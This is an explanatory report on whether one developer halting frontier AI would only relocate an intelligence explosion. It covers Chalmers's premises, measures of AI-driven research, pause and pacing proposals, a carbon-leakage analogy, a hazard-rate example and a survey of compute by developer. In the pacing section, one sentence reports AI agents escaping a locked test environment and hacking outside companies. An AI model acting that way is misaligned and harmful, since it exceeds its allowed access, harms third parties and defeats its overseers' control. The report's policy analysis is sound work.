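# Would a unilateral halt on frontier AI only move an intelligence explosion to other developers?

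## The intelligence explosion argument and what could stop it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the idea since the 1960s. By 2026 it had also become a practical dispute, because the companies developing frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Some people who fear an explosion want to stop or slow that work. A common reply is that if one company or country stops, the others will carry on, and the explosion will happen under a different developer. Whether that reply is right depends partly on what an explosion requires.

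### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, its successor could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favored building such a machine, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

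The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do, for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is a system as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

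1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

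He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should produce it faster. He bases the second premise on engineers' record of improving almost everything they build. If programming or machine learning produces a human-level system, more work on the same method should produce a better one.

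The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is Good's. That premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is better than the last by at least a fixed factor δ, a hundredfold improvement takes at most log 100 / log δ generations, which is 49 for a 10% gain each time (δ = 1.1). If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Whether there is an explosion or only a modest rise depends on which of these patterns is closer to the truth.

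The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller increases converge on a limit. In a later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude shrinking steps. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each system could build a successor that much better. Chalmers argues that it could because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing, unlike the average person, helped to give the world the computer. This intuition about humans is weak support for a claim about a long series of machines.

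However, the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and that is linked to other capacities people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. He also notes that the process could in principle start below human level, if a system that is weaker overall were good enough at improving AI. This version is closest to present-day systems.

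### What could stop it

A defeater is, roughly, something that stops an intelligence explosion that one would otherwise expect. Chalmers defines it a little more narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Diminishing returns that stall the process are not a defeater, because in that case the systems never had the capacity. He chose the narrower definition deliberately, because his conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevents an explosion counted as a defeater.

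His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the technology that AI research needs. People might no longer want to build more intelligent systems, or the systems might see no advantage in creating successors. Someone might also use law, money or military force to stop the research.

He sorts these by the principle that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages of energy or other resources. Motivational defeaters are failures of will, in which he includes both disinclination and active prevention. Prevention counts as motivational because it comes from someone's contrary motivation, even if a researcher whose laboratory the police have closed would see the closure as a circumstance. I think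 the distinction matters because a war can destroy the capacity to build AI, whereas prevention leaves that capacity in place and has to go on being enforced.

He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. He considers legal, financial or military prevention entirely possible, but doubts that it could succeed indefinitely.

A halt is an attempt at active prevention. Here it means stopping the development of more capable frontier models, whether or not existing models stay in use. The premises above are that AI+ and AI++ will exist, regardless of who builds them. If five developers could each complete the process and four stop, the conclusion still follows. A halt is therefore a defeater only if no other developer completes the process. A unilateral halt, in which one company or country stops without a matching commitment from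 its rivals, removes one candidate.

Chalmers heard this point when he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop them first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, similarly holds that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads. Neither claim follows from the argument for an intelligence explosion, which does not establish whether others could continue or would want to.

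### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". The figures since then show AI moving rapidly towards that point, from a low base.

The newest estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, succeeded at 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates vary widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

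OpenAI cautioned that some of that rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Most ideas still come from people. The researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Some of them said they worked out ideas for its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant.

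Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still had a human in the loop in every area that Anthropic measured.

Both companies are assessing themselves, and outsiders have had limited means of checking their claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey behind it was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast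 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research (summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). This is the best outside evidence so far, but it covers only one company and the kinds of task that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

However, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, noted in an August report that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. This need not conflict with METR's finding, since METR looked at later data and at internal models stronger than any the public had seen. The think tank also said that fully automated research might only keep progress on its present trend, if each further advance is harder to find.

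The METR reviewers found that Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. In the intelligence explosion Good described, progress would keep accelerating as each generation of models sped up work on the next. A single doubling of speed does not yet amount to that, and it is too little evidence to tell whether the acceleration will continue.

### Halt, pacing and delayed release

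People who want to "slow AI down" may have quite different measures in mind, and these bear on the process at different points.

The best-known proposal for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The halt would not have been unilateral, because the letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The proposal was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. Six months would not have been a defeater on Chalmers's timescale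 of decades and centuries, and the signatories did not present it as one. They wanted time to write shared safety protocols.

Pacing means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. The term spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed the statement on the first day, by Reuters' count, and the total eventually passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of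 automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also discussed pacing in an essay that September.

The signatories did not define what pacing would involve in practice. The Institute for Progress has proposed a conditional version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research and into safety work or new applications of existing models. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. This kind of pacing could allow more time for oversight, but it does not aim to prevent an intelligence explosion altogether.

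With a delayed release, the developer finishes a model but keeps it from the public until testing is complete. The leading companies' safety policies already include a version of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the companies commit to testing for dangerous capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions under which they would halt deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient. The policies also set conditions for halting development, which is a separate and much more demanding commitment.

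A hold on public release protects the public from a model that nobody has finished testing, but the developer can still use that model to help build its successor. This matters because the research that could contribute to an intelligence explosion happens inside the companies. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint.

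## Relocation, delay and prevention: what the argument claims

Most opponents of a halt expect other developers to finish the work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) describes a common intuition that China would continue "at more-or-less the same rate until it eventually takes the lead" after an American slowdown. The article disputes this intuition, but leading US politicians share it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to a Reuters report that Qi (2026) cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. President Trump opposed slowing down for much the same reason, as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

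Johnson and Trump were talking about losing a race. A person could share their worry without believing that an intelligence explosion will ever happen, since falling behind a rival harms a country economically and militarily anyway. This report concerns the argument about the explosion itself, which needs more premises than the slogan suggests.

### The five premises

The threshold below is the point at which AI systems become able to drive an intelligence explosion. Suppose that one company or country halts. The argument then runs:

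1. Some developer outside the halt could reach the threshold.
2. That developer would want to.
3. The halt would not slow that developer much.
4. That developer would arrive before the halt had served its purpose.
5. That developer would be a worse one to get there first.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, the halt only moves the explosion to other developers and is a waste of effort. If premise 5 is also true, the halt does harm.

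The same developer must have both the ability and the desire to continue. If a company has enough chips but doesn't want to go further, and a government wants to but has no chips, neither will continue unless one supplies the other. Chalmers's principle also requires reasonably favourable circumstances, which the halt may change. If the remaining developers (those whom the halt does not bind and who could still approach the frontier) have been copying the leader, they will have less new work to copy when the leader stops.

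The premise people most often leave unstated is about timing, and it depends on what the halt is for. A halt meant to prevent an intelligence explosion forever fails if one ever happens, but a halt meant to give researchers two more years to learn how to control AI systems succeeds if none happens within those two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes a plan of the second kind called a "surgical pause". If Western developers were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years, use the time for safety research, and still be first. A single leading company could in theory do this alone. The review also describes the plan's weakness, which is that nobody may know how close the dangerous point is or how far ahead the leading developer or country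 is.

A halt can have three results. It prevents an intelligence explosion if nobody reaches the threshold within the period under discussion, delays one if somebody reaches it later than anyone otherwise would have, and relocates one if a different developer reaches it. Delay and relocation usually occur together, because when the front-runner stops, the next developer needs more time to reach the threshold than the front-runner would have. Someone who claims that a halt "only relocates" an explosion therefore has to show that the delay would be too short to be worth anything, not just that a rival would carry on.

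The claim that the next developer would be worse has two common versions, one about countries and one about companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first in September, writing that not building the technology either hands it to authoritarian powers or deprives people of its benefits (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, giving as his first reason that authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still wants development to go more slowly, so he evidently doesn't think that every slowdown would let China determine the outcome. As Astral Codex Ten explained the second version in 2023, the firms that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a request to pause, so a pause without enforcement mainly holds back the careful ones. This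 version doesn't depend on a foreign rival, and it is a much stronger argument against voluntary halts than against legal ones.

### Whether anyone proposes a unilateral halt

People who campaign for a pause often reply that they have not proposed a unilateral one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps describing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps answering that China would never stop. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter protests. The piece supports this claim with quotations. PauseAI, which it describes as the biggest activist group in the area, asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of stopping, says the aim is for enough major powers to declare their willingness so that no country puts itself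 at a disadvantage by agreeing. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a series of protests, proposes a conditional pause that company leaders agree to first, then the US and China, then everyone else.

The reply accurately describes what these people want. A treaty might still work even if a purely American halt would fail, so an opponent would have to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

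But the argument still matters, partly because legislators may deliver something narrower than campaigners ask for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have promoted a bill that would ban the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (August 2026) attacked it as unilateral disarmament that would let other countries overtake America's leading companies. Companies could still train models on the computers they already have, so the bill is not quite a halt. The export ban also answers part of the objection, because it would restrict what foreign developers can buy, but the United States would still be acting alone.

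Some people now also defend acting alone. ChinaTalk concluded that the US could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, which would strengthen the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China. Any treaty short of a worldwide one also leaves some countries outside it. If the US and China both stopped, the same premises would apply to the remaining developers, though it would be harder to find one that met them all.

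### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When a country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, some of the emissions it avoids may occur abroad instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them (IPCC (2007)). If a group of countries cuts 100 tonnes and the rest of the world emits 27 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 27%, and global emissions still fall by 73 tonnes.

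The definition carries over to a halt on AI with risk in place of tonnes:

leakage = (increase in the yearly risk from everyone else) ÷ (yearly risk removed from the developer that halts)

Leakage includes only the increase in other developers' risk that the halt causes. If a rival was going to double its spending anyway, the extra risk is real but isn't leakage. Leakage of 0% means the others act as they would have without the halt. At 100%, they add as much risk as the halt removes, and above 100%, the halt increases total risk. A negative figure means the others do less because the leader has stopped.

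Published estimates of carbon leakage cover nearly this whole range. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. One study of American electricity put leakage at 42%, but according to the study, the total might exceed 100% after accounting for extra coal exports and greater gas production worldwide.

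The models also suggest ways to reduce leakage. Each additional tenth of world emissions covered by a scheme lowered the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Leakage also depends heavily on which countries join. One study in the review found that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. Tariffs on carbon-intensive imports, or subsidies to exposed producers, lowered the estimated rate by roughly another nine points. For AI, the closest counterpart to these measures is probably restricting chip exports.

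However, studies of what firms did after real carbon-pricing schemes began found less leakage than the models implied in some places and clear signs of it in others. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, but they did find that investment moved away from regulated regions, including in studies of French and German firms and of China's pilot schemes. Leakage may have been limited partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits in the early years, so the policy put little pressure on them to leave. A halt on frontier AI would put far more pressure on investors and staff than a modest carbon price does, so the trade finding offers little reassurance. The investment finding is closer to what people fear in AI, which is that money and researchers could go elsewhere.

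The channels of carbon leakage have rough parallels in AI. Carbon-intensive production moves to places with laxer rules. Similarly, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted in 2023 that a pause would drive the least safety-conscious researchers to laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that their governments would invest more to leap ahead. She also expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to rent computing power abroad (her full list is in Astral Codex Ten). Carbon also leaks through prices, because when some countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. Chips that a halted developer no longer buys could likewise become cheaper or easier for its rivals to get, if export rules allow the sale.

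Negative leakage in climate policy comes mostly from the spread of technology. Firms develop cleaner methods in response to a carbon price, and unregulated firms adopt them. Companies under the emissions schemes of Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, for example, also cut emissions at their unregulated sites. Leakage also seems to depend on the type of policy. An OECD study of manufacturing in 49 countries, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, found that carbon taxes and permit schemes raised the emissions embodied in imports, while support for technology and non-market rules tended to reduce them.

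In AI the leader's technology spreads too, but it speeds its followers up. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. The term covers any progress a follower makes more easily because a leader went first. A leader that halts stops providing this help, which could slow the others down. How much Chinese developers gain from drafting is an empirical question, but the carbon literature shows that a negative rate is a normal possibility and not just a product of how the rate is defined.

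None of these percentages is an estimate for AI. The IPCC cautioned that the simple ratio omits some of the effects one country's climate policy has on other countries. Frontier AI also differs from carbon emissions in that it comes from a handful of organisations whose leaders make strategic decisions, rather than from millions of sources that respond to prices.

### Why a single success is enough

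The harms also differ in a more basic way. Warming depends on the total quantity of greenhouse gas, so a policy with 27% leakage still achieves nearly three quarters of its intended benefit, but an intelligence explosion needs only one developer to succeed.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard account of this kind of difference in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). A public good benefits everybody in a community, whoever provides it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that there are other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest contribution, as with a dyke around an island, where the lowest stretch determines whether everyone's fields flood. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one good vaccine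 serves everybody.

Emissions cuts follow the summing rule, because each cut adds to the total. Discovering how to set off an intelligence explosion follows the best-shot rule, because the outcome depends on the most successful developer. Avoiding an explosion is therefore close to a weakest-link good, meaning that the world is about as safe as the least restrained developer capable of causing one allows.

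The incentives are worse than the dyke suggests, though. An islander gains nothing by leaving his own stretch low while his neighbours build theirs up, but a developer that carries on after its rivals have stopped may expect to gain a great deal, because it no longer has competition. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses weakest-link goods in one chapter and mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do, in another. A halt on AI resembles mutual restraint in the temptation to defect, even though its outcome depends on the weakest participant.

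The weakest-link rule is also too strong in one respect, because nobody knows which developers would succeed, or when. If five developers might each reach the threshold in a given year and one stops, the chance that any of them reaches it that year falls. A halt by one developer can therefore help without being anywhere near sufficient. How much it helps depends on how many others remain and how likely each is to succeed.

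### A worked example

Suppose that only three developers, A, B and C, could set off an intelligence explosion, with hazard rates of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 a year. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. (A rate of 0.20 gives about an 18% chance over a full year, slightly less than 20%, because the rate applies only to the cases that are still open.) These figures are invented, and the example assumes that they stay constant and that the developers succeed or fail independently. The rates can then be added, and the chance that somebody reaches the threshold within T years is

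P = 1 − e^(−RT)

where R is the sum of the rates. With all three at work R is 0.35, so over ten years P = 1 − e^(−3.5), or 97%.

If A halts completely and B and C don't respond, R falls to 0.15 and the ten-year probability to 78%. If B instead responds by speeding up from 0.10 to 0.14, leakage is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%, and the probability is 85%. If B depended on A's work and slows to 0.07 without a leader to follow, leakage is −15% and the probability is 70%.

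| Case | A | B | C | Leakage | Explosion within 10 years | Even odds reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 97% | 2.0 years |
| A halts, B unchanged | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0% | 78% | 4.6 years |
| A halts, B speeds up | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 20% | 85% | 3.6 years |
| A halts, B slows down | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −15% | 70% | 5.8 years |

Leakage is low in every row, and below the average for carbon, but an explosion would probably still happen within the decade because of the risk B and C pose on their own. By the standards of climate policy, A's halt would be a success, since at least 80% of the risk it removes stays removed. To bring the ten-year probability below one half, however, A's halt would have to cut the combined rate for B and C from 0.15 to less than 0.07, which means leakage of about −40%. Otherwise, the halt would have to bind B as well. How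 much of the total risk a halt needs to cover requires a separate calculation.

Without a halt, A reaches the threshold first in about 55 of a hundred hypothetical versions of the decade. If A stops and B and C do not react, one of them still reaches it within the ten years in 36 of those 55, and nobody does in the other 19. In a further 42 versions, B or C would have been first anyway, and in the last 3 nobody would have succeeded even with A at work. The halt therefore prevents an explosion for the decade in 19 cases and relocates one in 36, even though leakage is zero. Relocation on this scale requires only that B and C continue their work, so whether they would speed up is just part of the problem.

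The leakage formula must use yearly rates, because ten-year probabilities do not add up the way yearly rates do. When B speeds up, it adds back about 7 of the 19 percentage points that the halt had removed from the ten-year probability. Leakage calculated from those figures would be 38%, even though B has replaced only a fifth of the yearly risk that A gave up.

The result also depends on the choice of ten years. Over thirty years, the probability is close to 100% without a halt and 99% with one, so A's halt does almost nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion permanently. Over three years, the halt lowers the probability from 65% to 36%. If safety researchers need three years to work out how to keep advanced systems under control, A's halt raises their chance of getting that long from 35% to 64%, or to 57% if B speeds up. The same figures that make the halt look hopeless over a longer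 period therefore imply that the argument's premise, that rivals would arrive before the halt had served its purpose, is probably false in this case. But the extra time is useful only if B and C would adopt what the researchers found, because A would no longer be the one building the systems.

### What constant rates leave out

A real developer's chance of reaching the threshold rises as it makes progress, and a follower that is well behind has almost no chance at first. In the simplest case, every developer's progress is fixed in advance. If A would arrive in two years, B in three and C in five, a halt by A gains exactly one year. There is no risk during that year, and B arrives for certain at the end of it. Assuming constant rates therefore overstates the risk just after a halt and understates it in later years. If AI systems do more and more of the research, the remaining developers' rates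 will also rise over time, whatever A does.

The developers' chances are not independent either. Present methods may be unable to produce an intelligence explosion at all, in which case all three rates are zero. If the probability of that is one half, the ten-year figures fall from 97% and 78% to 48% and 39%. The benefit of A's halt also halves, from 19 percentage points to about 10, because in half of the cases no developer could have caused an explosion.

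The example also keeps A's rate at zero throughout, but halts end. Chips keep improving while A isn't training larger models, so A might resume with a sudden jump instead of progressing gradually. Astral Codex Ten calls this problem compute overhang and gives it as a reason a short pause could be worse than none, since sudden progress gives people less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. A also may not be free to choose when it resumes. Belrose expected that as countries outside a pause caught up, political pressure to lift it would grow inside the countries that had stopped, making a gradual and careful restart hard to manage. In that case, A's rate returns to 0.20 or higher with B and C closer behind than before, and each of the three has less room to slow down if its own tests reveal something alarming.

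## Who could carry on if the leaders stopped

The worked example used three invented developers. The number of real developers left would depend on who stops and on what a company needs to continue without them. Premise 1 concerns only ability, so a developer counts here even if its owners or government would rather stop too.

### What a developer needs

Frontier development takes specialised chips, electricity to run them, money and skilled staff. Developers also need new chips every year, because each generation of models has generally needed far more computing than the last. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 660,000 units made up roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the whole stock was about 22 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another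 23 million in 2026. A developer that kept its 2025 chips and bought no more would lose about half its share of the world's compute in a year.

A falling share matters less once the leaders have stopped, because the remaining developers then need only enough compute to reach the threshold. Nobody knows how much that is. Several developers could get there if it is close to what the largest companies already own, but very few could if it takes a few more generations of growth.

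Matching today's best model once is much easier than improving on it year after year. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make much else or try many new designs. Matching also gets easier over time. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites research showing that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute that went into today's best model could train its equal in about 27 months without buying more chips. But the leading companies discover many of these efficiency gains, so the gains would probably come more slowly after a halt.

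A developer that wants to advance the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from training on other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The reported reasons include fear of the White House and his view that copying would at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it hard to overtake them. The same article describes important original work by Chinese laboratories, especially on efficiency. They therefore have research ability, but they have not yet shown that they can lead.

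Developers differ greatly in how much they can spend on AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi are better placed than the start-ups because they can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

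China has plenty of electricity, but developers also need chips to use it. Weaker chips offset part of this advantage because they need more electricity to do the same work. Heim estimated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match a cluster of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips, and that doing so would take more energy and engineering.

Skilled staff are probably not what holds China back. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese researchers had made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The model in *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the claim that talent cannot make up for a very large shortage of chips. In that model, a research workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers run out of compute to test their ideas. *Why America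 Wins* goes too far, however, in arguing that even a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would barely matter. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the group's own figures imply that four times the talent would make progress nearly twice as fast.

### The developers

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. According to 9to5Mac, xAI claimed in August that its Grok 4.6 was about level with Claude Fable 5.

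The other Chinese laboratories have similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index. In September, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE. VentureBeat reported 39 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at the end of that month with 58. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the September scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

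The gap looks smaller on other measures. On Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by only 39 points, or 2.7%, in March, as Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, that lead means users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The margin is narrow, but many everyday questions are too easy to show which model is more capable.

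Specialised tests can mislead in the same way. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% on turning such flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these results when the economist Noah Smith discussed them in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Smith also pointed out that Anthropic had finished training the original Mythos in January, months before outsiders saw it, and that the company says it has better models in-house. Comparisons of released models therefore understate how far ahead the leaders are.

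Outside the US and China, the developer claiming the smallest gap with the leaders is the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, estimated in September that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, though he was judging his own employer's work. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France also train their own models but are probably further behind.

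| Developer | Capability | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 on the index, late 2026 | Over ten times the 2025 spending of MiniMax and Z.ai combined |
| OpenAI | Between 47 and 65, late 2026 | 5–10% of the world's, 2024–25 |
| Google | Between 47 and 65, late 2026 | About 15% of the world's, 2024–25 |
| Meta | Between 47 and 65, late 2026 | One of five companies with 71% between them, end of 2025 |
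| xAI | Claims rough parity with Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | About 3% of the world's, end of 2025 |
| Moonshot | 47, late 2026 | – |
| Xiaomi | 46, September 2026 | – |
| Z.ai | 45, September 2026 | Less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 39, September 2026 | About 1% of the world's, 2024–25 |
| ByteDance | 39 Arena points behind the leader, March 2026 | Includes a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway |
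| Alibaba | – | Runs its own cloud business |
| Institute of Foundation Models | About six months behind, by its own estimate, September 2026 | Depends on American chip exports |
| Mistral, Cohere | Probably further behind | – |

The shares for Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek come from AI Futures Project, and the others come from Epoch. All the shares are rough estimates, and a company's share of the world's chips includes many that it rents to customers or uses for other things.

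### Why the compute ratios differ

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 3.5 to 1 up to 16 to 1, mostly because they compare different things.

Estimates of national compute agree fairly well, with the US holding about 5 to 10 times as much as China. AI Futures Project estimated that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, or 5 to 1. Epoch's customs data suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, or roughly 7 to 1. The research organisation Forethought puts the ratio at about 9 to 1, and Heim put it at about 10 to 1 in 2025.

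Smuggling alone could explain a spread of that size. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled chips gives China about 7% of the world's stock, and adding the high end gives it about 13%. The US has 72%, so the ratio of US to Chinese compute could be anywhere from about 6 to 1 to about 11 to 1. National figures also count chips by location, and Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries, so the ratio of compute in use is probably lower.

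80,000 Hours puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 16 to 1, but the figure appears to come from an Institute for Progress comparison of leading laboratories. Forethought's ratio of 3.5 to 1 compares one laboratory from each country. Both can be right if American compute is spread across more large laboratories than Chinese compute is. The 16 to 1 ratio would then compare the two groups of laboratories, and the 3.5 to 1 ratio only the largest laboratory in each group.

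The most useful figure for judging a halt is how much compute one project could gather. AI Futures Project assumed that China might put two thirds of its compute into a single national effort. If China has 10% of the world's compute, that effort would have nearly 7%, about the share the group estimated for OpenAI. The world's stock of compute has also grown a great deal since then. A pooled Chinese project could therefore be large enough to work at the frontier, even though no Chinese company has that much compute today.

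### China's supply of chips

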